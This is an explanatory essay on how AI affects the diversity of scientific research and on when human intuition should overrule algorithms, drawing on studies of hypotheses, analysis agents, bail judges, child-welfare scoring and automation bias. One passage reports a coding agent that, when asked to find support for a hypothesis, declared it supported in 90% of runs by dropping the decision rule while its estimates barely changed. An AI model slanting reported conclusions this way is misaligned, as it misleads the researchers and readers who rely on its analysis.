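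According to the abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". This claim is stronger than the evidence, because the team compared AI papers with other papers, not whole fields before and after they adopted AI. If AI papers are fewer than one in a hundred, the rest may cover as wide a range of topics as ever. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI research replaced other research instead of adding to it. The 4.63% is also a distance on an abstract map, so nobody can convert it into a number of abandoned questions.

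Papers that share a method may cluster even if the method hasn't narrowed research. Studies that use telescopes presumably cover less ground than physics as a whole, but that doesn't mean telescopes have narrowed physics. Because the map is based on titles and abstracts, shared phrases such as "neural network" may also have placed AI papers close together even when their subjects were far apart.

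The gains for individual scientists may not come from AI either, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt it and would have published more anyway. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but such a comparison can't account for everything that makes someone successful. They say they cannot fully establish cause. Most of their data also predate chatbots, so they call their analysis of language models preliminary.

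AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is a counterexample. Working out one structure used to take weeks of difficult experiments. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI’s perfection problem* (2026), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that AlphaFold did not replace the older methods, and that scientists went on to study a broader range of proteins. The effect of a shared tool may depend on how much of the field it covers. AlphaFold covers virtually every known protein, so it gave scientists more options than they had before. However, scientists can study more proteins without asking more kinds of questions about them.

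### What language models propose

Scientists now also ask language models for hypotheses. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how varied these hypotheses are. They extracted the puzzle and its background from each of 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review), removed passages that gave away the authors' own hypotheses, and gave the rest to 26 language models. Each author then received five of the resulting hypotheses and rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability and their own willingness to adopt it. In all, 6,749 scientists rated 25,139 hypotheses.

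Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, which answer without first reasoning through the problem. Their hypotheses for the same paper were more alike than those of any other group. A scientist who asks four such chatbots for ideas may get much the same idea four times and take the agreement as a sign that the idea is good. Five reasoning models produced a wider range of hypotheses.

Each puzzle had only one set of human hypotheses, from the paper's authors, so Bao and colleagues could not measure how much several human teams would have differed, or say whether reasoning models' hypotheses varied more or less than people's. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

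The models were especially weak at proposing *null hypotheses*, which claim that there is no effect, difference or relationship. The null hypothesis is often the most important of a scientist's multiple working hypotheses, because if it is true, no other explanation is needed. According to the study's abstract, no model spontaneously proposes one. The results are milder. People proposed null hypotheses infrequently, and every model did so less often. Even the two systems that could search the web rarely produced one. Bao and colleagues think this is because scientists seldom publish null results, so the models see few of them in training.

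People might narrow the range even if the models didn't. The scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, although they rated these as less novel. A hypothesis's probability influenced their willingness to adopt it about two and a half times as much as its novelty did. If scientists choose this way, a longer and more varied list of suggestions may not change what they study.

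Bao and colleagues then analysed 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Other things changed around that time too, and a chatbot used to polish an abstract may cut a null result that the paper still reports. The analysis is also not quite independent support for Hao and colleagues, because James Evans is an author of both studies, and both identify AI papers with the same program and measure topics on the same kind of map.

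### When does shared advice do harm?

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated a research field in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, because real fields are hard to experiment on. In their main setting, 100 teams work on the same problem. Each team's strategy is a list of 20 yes-or-no decisions, which in a search for a drug might include which software to use for predictions and how to recruit patients. The value of each decision depends on nine of the others, so a change that helps one team may hurt another.

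An AI can advise on 10 of the 20 decisions. In each round, a team has a 10% chance of looking at its most successful neighbour's strategy and copying it if it is better. Otherwise, the team either asks the AI or tries changing one decision within its own expertise. It keeps a change only if it improves the strategy.

In the basic version, the AI advises every team to copy those ten decisions from the team that is currently doing best. For example, if the leading team tests its drug in city hospitals, it might use software that suits hospital records but may be useless to a team that works through village clinics. The advice therefore helps only if teams can make the ten decisions more or less separately from the other ten.

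Fazelpour and colleagues varied how separate the two halves were. When at least 80% of the links between decisions stayed within the same half, low or moderate use of the AI led the community to better strategies than it found without the AI. At 70% or less, the AI made little difference, and heavy use did harm.

The AI made the teams' strategies less varied in every setting, by 25% on average. Communities with separable problems found better strategies even as they lost variety. But teams that copied the current leader sometimes settled on a good strategy before anyone had found a better one, and teams that asked for advice that did not suit them wasted rounds they could have spent exploring.

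The AI's long-term effect was worst in communities with the most expertise. When each team could explore only five of the 20 decisions on its own, the community kept a small benefit from the AI. When each could explore 15, the AI helped at first but often left the community worse off in the end.

The teams in this simulation don't over-trust the machine, because each knows exactly how good any suggestion is and rejects it at once if it doesn't help. The community's research can still narrow, because each team considers only whether the advice improves its own strategy, not whether everyone else is making the same choice. Individual scrutiny may therefore not be enough to prevent a monoculture. Fazelpour and colleagues expect bad advice to do more harm in real research, where scientists often can't tell how good it is until much later.

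They also tried two remedies. In the first, the AI copied a randomly chosen team from the top tenth instead of always copying the leader, which helped only when the problem was separable. In the second, the AI told each team which single change would most improve its own strategy. This helped under a much wider range of conditions, and at low rates of use it preserved variety. It worked even better when teams spent their own effort on decisions the AI could not advise on.

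But the personalised AI had complete information about each team's strategy and the exact value of every change, which no real system has. The model also leaves out the possibility that personalised advice would reinforce what a team already believes.

### Do AI analysts all choose the same methods?

Scientists can also hand a whole analysis to an AI. Two research groups have compared AI agents with large numbers of human teams that had analysed the same data, and the research groups reached rather different conclusions.

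In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 164 human teams that had used records of 720 million trades to test six hypotheses about how a futures market had changed. They gave the model the same instructions and a description of the data, and had it write the code for the analysis. On hypotheses that required many decisions, the AI's results varied much less than the human teams' results and were also shifted away from them.

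The AI chose from a narrower set of methods than the human teams did. To estimate a trend, it mostly fitted a straight line to the raw values, while human teams also often calculated average percentage changes. It almost never used daily data, although many people did, and it rarely removed unusual values or the periods when the market opened and closed. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices. Huang and colleagues call these differences "AI errors", by which they mean departures from human practice, and they take no position on who was right.

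Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found more variety. They used a study in which 73 human teams had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The human teams had the same data, but their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the same question, and compared them with 20 of the human teams:

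| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates produced | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Immigration reduces support | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| No clear effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Immigration increases support | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

Codex tried about as many methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried about three times as many. No AI analysis exactly matched any human one. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, while Claude Code used each method in 70% of its runs.

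Trying more methods did not produce a wider range of answers. Claude Code's estimates clustered around zero, and few were clearly positive. For three of the seven measures of support for social policy, its estimates were significantly less spread out than the human teams'. In this respect, the social science result is closer to the finance result than their headlines suggest.

The remaining disagreement may have several causes. The groups used different models and tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues also let the agents search the web, where they could in principle have found the published results of the 73 teams, while Huang and colleagues did not.

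Less variation is not necessarily worse, since some of the variation between human teams must come from mistakes. Neither group knew the true answer, so neither could tell whether the AI's results were closer to it. The practical danger is that if ten laboratories use the same agent and reach the same conclusion, readers may count ten confirmations when they have little more than one. Radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's prediction and their own reading of the same scan as independent evidence.

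### Are redundant and failed efforts useful?

Some researchers want AI to handle all of research, from forming hypotheses to publishing results. Julio Ottino and Brian Uzzi, professors of management and organisations at Northwestern University, think science could miss some discoveries as a result. In a *Science* article quoted by Kellogg Insight, they write that "the scientific system thrives on inefficiency". They see redundant efforts, failed attempts and divergent paths as sources of discovery, and they expect pressure for efficiency to produce more work across a narrower range.

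Simple arithmetic supports Ottino and Uzzi's argument for inefficiency when laboratories try different approaches. Suppose any one approach to a problem has a 20% chance of working. If ten laboratories try ten unrelated approaches, there is an 89% chance that at least one will succeed, although most of the ten will look like a waste afterwards. If all ten follow the same recommendation, the chance is still 20%, however fast they work. Repeating an approach can expose a mistake in the first attempt, but it adds far less than trying a new one. However, the argument doesn't show how much inefficiency is enough, and most wasted work in science presumably leads nowhere.

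Bao and colleagues point out that much of what scientists know about what doesn't work is in abandoned notebooks and rejected grant applications, which no model is trained on. An automated laboratory could keep better records of its failures than people do, if its owners wanted it to.

One reply to Ottino and Uzzi is that capable systems can be told to vary their assumptions. A human team may need months to repeat an analysis with a different method, while an agent can run it 20 times with 20 different starting points. Huang and colleagues gave the AI the same instructions as the human teams, so their experiment shows what it does by default, and asking for unusual methods might have widened its choices. Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents told to take the view of a researcher opposed to immigration chose different methods but reached much the same overall estimates and conclusions.

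The same flexibility can be dangerous. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, though its estimates hardly changed. It mostly did this by leaving out the rule for deciding what counts as support. Anyone who asks for varied analyses therefore has to fix that rule beforehand, or the variety makes it easier to pick a preferred conclusion.

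Someone also has to know which assumptions to vary, and a model asked for ideas may miss important ones. Judging by the evidence from Bao and colleagues, it would rarely suggest that there is no effect, although a user who knows this can ask it to consider that possibility.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that even if AI becomes better than people at every part of research, people can confirm its accuracy in new areas only with a check that is at least partly independent of it. Without that concern, a field might reasonably accept some narrowing in exchange for better results. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that scientists who work to understand results that already hold up have less time to find new ones.

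## When is human intuition worth setting against a machine's conclusion?

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. When Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked how they knew, the nurses at first could not say. The researchers went back through particular cases with them and identified the signs the nurses had responded to. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) recounts the study as a success for intuition. A diagnostic program written from the textbooks of the time would have ignored some of the signs and might have misread others.

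The nurses' hunches would qualify as the partly independent check on AI that Heidari and Mohseni call for, because they were based on evidence that no program had. But many hunches are based on weaker evidence and feel just as convincing.

### What a hunch can add

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi called what people know but cannot fully put into words *tacit knowledge*. Carter applies the idea to language models in *Intuition in the Age of AI*, an essay for Harvard's school of public health. People who work with these models often feel that an answer is almost right before they can say what is wrong with it, and engineers describe sensing that a model's output is off before the measurements show it. These are anecdotes, with no count of how often the output felt wrong but was fine.

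Intuition can also change as a case unfolds. In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting companies, expecting them to choose between two options. The commanders usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another option only if they couldn't fix the problem. A commander's first impression of a fire is therefore a starting point that they keep testing.

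Researchers can develop intuition about a problem by revising their understanding each time a rival explanation survives a test or fails one. Someone with good intuition knows which results would be surprising, and so which of a machine's conclusions to question. Someone who receives only finished analyses has less chance to develop it.

### Formulas against experts

Experts have rarely predicted better than simple formulas in studies that compared them. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies, and the experts did not clearly do better than the formula or table in any of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal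 in another 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 8. Those 8 studies had nothing obvious in common. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

The formulas' advantage is modest, but in most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula had and more. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. The formula used only an aptitude score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus further tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They did about as well as the formula for women and worse for men. Any useful impressions the counsellors got from meeting the students did not noticeably improve their predictions.

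Expert judgment suffers partly because it is inconsistent. In a study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each score, turned the weights into a formula, and tested it on new cases. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each formula used only its clinician's own weights, so its advantage must have come from applying them the same way every time.

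These studies may not apply well to the neonatal nurses, who were noticing an illness already under way. In most of the studies, people had to predict behaviour or the course of an illness, often months ahead. The studies also compared an expert with a formula, and did not show what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and decides whether to overrule it.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The researcher should then disregard the formula. Broken legs are too rare for its makers to have included them, but this one is enough to rule out the trip.

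The example shows how strong a reason for overruling a prediction has to be. An 84% chance means odds of about 5 to 1 that he will go, so a new fact should reverse the prediction only if it favors his not going by more than 5 to 1. A hip cast easily meets that standard, but a colleague's remark that he seemed tired probably does not.

Experts tend to see exceptions to a formula where there are none. Grove and Meehl argue that if experts' reasons for departing from formulas were right more often than not, experts would beat formulas overall, and they do not. Meehl's example of a hip cast, which would keep someone from a predicted trip to the cinema, is a special case because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows its effect. When a parole board senses that a prisoner has reformed, both the change and its effect on his behaviour are uncertain.

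They also admit that experts disagree with formulas for different reasons, which leaves a gap in this argument. Some disagreements come from a real broken leg and many from inconsistency, and the bad ones may hide the good ones. Suppose a formula gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, an expert gets 60, and they disagree about 30. One of them must be right in each disagreement, so the formula is right in 20 and the expert in 10. An expert who always overrules the formula lowers the score from 70 to 60. But if 5 of the 30 are clear broken legs and the expert is right about 4 of them, overruling the formula only in those 5 cases would raise the score to 73.

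Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that experts accept that the formula usually does better and set a high threshold for overruling it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether this works.

### Where intuition can be learned

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein much of his studying its successes. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain signs that predict what will happen, and they have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those signs.

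Intuition can become reliable when a situation offers signs that predict the outcome and a person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A neonatal nurse meets both conditions. Infections produce early signs, the nurse sees many babies, and tests soon show which ones were ill. A stock trader gets plenty of practice and quick feedback but lacks reliable signs. If public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, people would buy it until the price already reflected the prediction. Twenty years of trading can therefore make a trader very confident without making their hunches any better.

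People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands in between, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

Job titles are only a rough guide to whose intuition is reliable. James Shanteau's review of research on many occupations found expertise among test pilots, livestock judges and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may have excellent intuition about unpaid invoices and little about fraud, so an employer should ask how good someone's judgement is on the kind of question the machine has answered.

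Feeling sure of an intuition doesn't show that it is worth setting against a machine's conclusion. Kahneman learned this in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate well and could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he kept feeling confident in them. The ten-cent answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle also feels right, though the correct answer is five cents.

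A machine's answer can also shape the intuition meant to check it. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 give much higher estimates of its price than people who are first asked about $30,000. Kahneman and Klein would expect a gap of about $35,000. People influenced in this way confidently deny that the first number affected them. Someone who reads a program's estimate before consulting their intuition may therefore not be checking it independently.

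### Overruling a machine at work

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls reporting possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that used official records to score each call's risk from 1 to 20. If the program scored the risk that a child would be taken from home at 18 or more, it flagged the call, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed the program wrong data, often zeros where the records held something else, so workers had unknowingly been given some wrong scores.

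De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done:

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls studied | about 45% |
| Flagged by the program | 66% |
| Flagged, but only because of the error | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Other calls shown a score of 11 to 15 | around 30% |

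The workers took the program's scores into account, investigating 71% of the calls that deserved a flag after it arrived, up from 58% before. But they also caught many calls that it had scored too low. Even when the score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low, they investigated calls that deserved a flag about as often as calls that had one. Among investigated calls with scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to the family in more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

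They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and spotted them clearly only at the top of the scale. They may have feared leaving a child in danger more than an unnecessary visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the corrected score as the right answer, though it is also only a prediction. The figures don't show that any worker noticed a mistake, since someone who listened to the caller, read the records and gave the score little weight would also have investigated more of the underestimated calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still see the original records, where the data were correct, and that they had learned the job without a score. New staff might not do as well, particularly if relying on the score deprives them of the practice that intuition needs.

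Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when setting bail. They found that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The data come from one US city, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, so courts elsewhere may differ.

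Kahneman and Klein's conditions help to explain the judges' results. It is hard for anyone to predict whether a defendant will commit an offence or miss a court date. Judges also get one-sided feedback, because they never learn whether the people they detain would have behaved well if released. The child-welfare workers may well have done better because they were correcting a program that had bad data, and they had the good data in front of them. This is fairly close to the broken-leg case, whereas the judges were disagreeing with a program that, as far as anyone knows, was working properly. Feedback probably doesn't explain why the child-welfare workers did better, since they too may never hear what became of a family they decided not to visit.

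Making judges follow the algorithm more often may not help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. If the judges' overrides were as bad as the other study suggests, we might expect misconduct to have fallen. However, the effect on the judges faded soon after the election and may have been too brief to show up in the misconduct data.

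### Doubting a machine that is right

The same independence that lets people catch a machine's errors can lead them to reject its good advice. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to disregard an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues made the idea well known in 2015. As De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise this research, people may prefer human judgement even after seeing clear evidence that the algorithm predicts better, and will knowingly accept less accuracy for some control over its output. They abandon an algorithm sooner when it repeats the same kind of mistake.

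De-Arteaga and colleagues think the type of task affects whether people trust an algorithm too much or too little. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an engine is on fire. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting, such as predicting sales or a student's grades, where even the best algorithm will often be wrong. People who expect perfect forecasts will quickly lose faith in a good algorithm.

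Alex Moehring and colleagues showed fact-checkers an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true (interview in Krass 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*). When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overruled it even when it gave a 95% chance. If that figure is accurate, the odds are 19 to 1, so a fact-checker would need separate evidence pointing the other way by more than 19 to 1 to justify overruling the AI. The researchers attributed most of the loss to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information, which they treated as much better than it was.

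The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists whom Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied. Seeing its predictions made the radiologists more accurate when it was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, so on average their accuracy did not improve. Moehring says they gave the AI too little weight and counted twice the evidence that both they and the AI had used.

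Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is four times as likely to appear in a patient with pneumonia as in one without it. A doctor who began at even odds should now think pneumonia 80% likely. If the AI also estimates 80% from that shadow alone, the doctor's estimate should stay at 80%. A doctor who treats the AI's figure as new evidence will multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and conclude that pneumonia is 94% likely.

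*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens when a person double-counts information they share with an AI. If the two have mostly different information, the AI always helps despite this mistake. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the person's judgment worse, and it would be better to withhold its advice, but a strong enough AI still helps. By the same reasoning, a hunch adds most when it draws on information the machine did not have.

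### What advantage is left?

Human judgement seldom adds enough to achieve *complementarity*, where a person and a machine together do better than either alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 comparisons, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two. When the machine was better than the person, adding the person made the results worse. The losses came in tasks where people made decisions. Combinations did better at creating content, and MIT Sloan lists creative work with generative AI among the promising uses. This may be because a writer can keep one good sentence from a draft and throw away the rest, whereas someone deciding on bail usually has to accept or reject the recommendation.

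The standard is strict, because a team can fall short of it and still beat the person alone, as the dermatology physicians did with CORA. Vaccaro's team also included only studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models. Newer studies have not shown reliable complementarity in decisions. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, but no automatic rule could turn that into a gain.

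The value of a hunch also depends on how good the machine is. Suppose an experienced analyst feels uneasy about half of a program's wrong conclusions and only 5% of its right ones, which would be an impressive record. In 1,000 conclusions, the unease would work out roughly as follows:

| Program's accuracy | Wrong conclusions that cause unease | Right conclusions that cause unease | Chance that the unease is justified |
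|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 95% | 25 | 48 | 34% |
| 99% | 5 | 50 | 9% |

If there are only two possible answers, the analyst should overrule the 80% accurate program whenever they feel uneasy about its conclusion. Overruling the 95% accurate program on unease alone would do more harm than good. The analyst's intuition is just as good, but this program makes fewer errors, so a larger share of their alarms are false.

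Even when a program has become too accurate for an analyst to overrule it on a hunch, unease can still be a good reason to check its conclusion. If a missed error costs 50 times as much as a check, an analyst whose checks catch 60% of errors should check any conclusion with more than a 3.3% chance of being wrong. Checking everything from the 99% program would waste money because only 1% of its conclusions are wrong, but the ones that cause unease are worth checking because 9% of them are wrong.

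How fast people's advantage shrinks will depend on where it comes from. Where people and machines work from the same file, formulas had already caught up by 1954, and stronger models are likely to widen the gap. People keep their advantage longer when they see or hear information the machine doesn't receive, as the child-welfare workers did when they listened to the caller. A more capable model alone would not remove that advantage, but a program that could listen to the call might.

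Expert knowledge can also be programmed into a machine. After researchers had learned the warning signs from the neonatal nurses, they confirmed them with nurses at another hospital and made a course to teach new staff. Signs clear enough to teach in a course are probably clear enough to program. The nurses would then have an advantage only in noticing signs that nobody had yet identified and in recognising a baby who fits no pattern they have seen. Kahneman and Klein count recognising that a situation is new as a mark of real expertise. This ability is also the hardest to test, because researchers would have to find cases that are new to both the expert and the machine.

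## What makes people check machine conclusions again?

An employer who persuades staff to catch more of a machine's errors may still end up with more errors overall, because staff may also reject more of the machine's good advice. If the machine is 95% accurate, raising the catch rate by 20 points adds 10 correct answers in every 1,000 cases, but each extra point of good advice rejected removes 9.5. The remedy therefore does harm if rejections rise by two points. At that accuracy, the catch rate has to rise by 19 points to make up for each point of good advice lost, compared with 4 points for a machine that is 80% accurate.

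The trade-off between catching wrong advice and rejecting right advice is easier when a missed error does more harm than a needless rejection, or when people who doubt the machine look further instead of giving a wrong answer. A test of a remedy has to report how people respond to both right and wrong advice, but many tests concentrate on wrong advice.

### Making people answer for accuracy

Someone who expects to defend a decision has a reason to look for evidence before making it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 by having 181 people do a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors.

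Accountability had less effect on professionals. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were in the 1998 simulator study in which every pilot shut down an engine on a false alert, and found no significant difference in performance. Airline pilots already have many reasons to get things right, so another may add little. The study may also have had too few pilots to detect a modest benefit.

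Accountability may matter most when the aid is poor. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. People with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

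Telling people that they are accountable is simple, but managers can easily hold them accountable for the wrong thing. A reviewer who has to clear 60 cases an hour is being held accountable for speed. Managers who judge by results may also blame someone who rightly trusted a very reliable machine on the day it failed. Staff who expect that may overrule good advice to protect themselves.

### Warnings and practice with failures

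The easiest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes, but this seems to do little. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes her team's comparison of people with and without an aid. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, and half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, and that their other instruments were always right.

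People followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none. People with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for people without an aid.

These people underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Lowering their opinion of it further would not have addressed the problem, which was that they didn't look at the other instruments. Taking the aid away would have been worse, because people with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and people without it to about 84.

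Training can do more than a warning. In another experiment that Skitka's team published in 2000, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A wrong directive gives people something to be suspicious of, which prompts them to remember their training, but nothing prompts them when an alert is missing.

People may need to see a machine fail before they check its conclusions again. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 participants who ran a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. They showed some participants rare failures of the aid during training. Participants checked too little in general, but those who had seen the aid fail checked more. Those who followed a false diagnosis tended to be the ones who checked least. Checking could be measured because researchers know which readings in a simulated plant would confirm or refute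 a diagnosis, and can count how many of them a person looked at. This partly addresses Neville Moray's complaint that nobody knows how much checking would have been enough.

With 24 participants, the experiment was better suited to detecting a change in checking than a fall in errors. The effect of training may also wear off as people use a reliable machine for months and see nothing go wrong. An organisation that demonstrates a new tool on cases it handles well is training people to check less, as ten correct suggestions in a row probably did for the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study.

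Seeing a machine fail can also cause algorithm aversion. Training should avoid this better if it shows which kinds of cases the machine gets wrong and how to check them, not just that it fails.

### Showing how sure the machine is

A single figure for a machine's reliability doesn't help people judge a particular case. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases and a pilot working alone is right in 70. A pilot who knows only those figures does best to follow the aid every time, and gets 80 right. Now suppose the aid also displays its confidence, which is 95% in 60 of the cases and 57.5% in the other 40. The pilot can follow it in the 60 and rely on their own judgement in the 40. If they are still right 70% of the time in those 40, they will get 57 + 28 = 85 right.

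McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped to detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw its confidence continually updated. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

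Counting stalls is a good test of a remedy because a pilot can stall by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. The display therefore seems to have helped overall, rather than just making pilots more suspicious. It also takes only a glance to read. But it depends on the machine's confidence being accurate. If it showed high confidence in a wrong answer, people would presumably be less likely to check that answer.

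### Explanations

Many researchers hoped that if a machine gave its reasons, people would notice when the reasons were bad. Early studies seemed to support this, because people with explanations did better than people without a machine. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the machine in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to accept every answer would also have seemed to help. In one study about nutrition, people alone were right 46% of the time, the machine 75% and the two together 74%.

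Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants. Across three tasks, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with simply showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept its answer in both cases.

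In a pilot study with 50 people in each condition, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words in a beer review that supported the AI's answer. For another group, they also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer. Highlighting both sides reduced over-reliance, presumably because a reader who might have stopped at a glowing first sentence also saw the complaint at the end. Yet people did better overall when only the supporting words were highlighted. The team then tried highlighting both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve results either.

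Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that such results occur because evaluating every explanation takes effort. People instead form a general view of the machine's competence, and they treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever its content.

Explanations may help more when they make an answer easier to check, as Vasconcelos's finding about effort suggests. Anyone can trace a highlighted route through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall. But a reader shown highlighted words in a review still has to judge the whole review to know whether the AI weighed them properly.

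Wording that expresses doubt may also help. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found less over-reliance when a language model prefaced answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". This alone doesn't show whether people also rejected more right answers.

### Evidence in place of explanations

Warren's team asked whether people would do better with the evidence itself. In their experiment, 208 people looked at eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false and given a percentage for its certainty. With one click, participants could open two documents that the model had used. They had five minutes to choose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. Some saw the model's reasons for its verdict, some saw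 its reasons for being certain or uncertain, and the rest saw no reasons.

| Participants saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Reasons made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, but they did make people less likely to open the documents. This suggests that some readers treated the reasons as a substitute for the evidence. That did no measurable harm here, but half of the verdicts were wrong, so people may have become wary early on.

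Participants told right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, using 73.4% of the right ones and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Warren and colleagues credit the evidence, but every participant had access to it, so there was no comparison group without it. Pre-testing offers some support for their explanation. At first, the researchers asked people to judge whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers had to change the question and add a time limit to get people to consider the AI.

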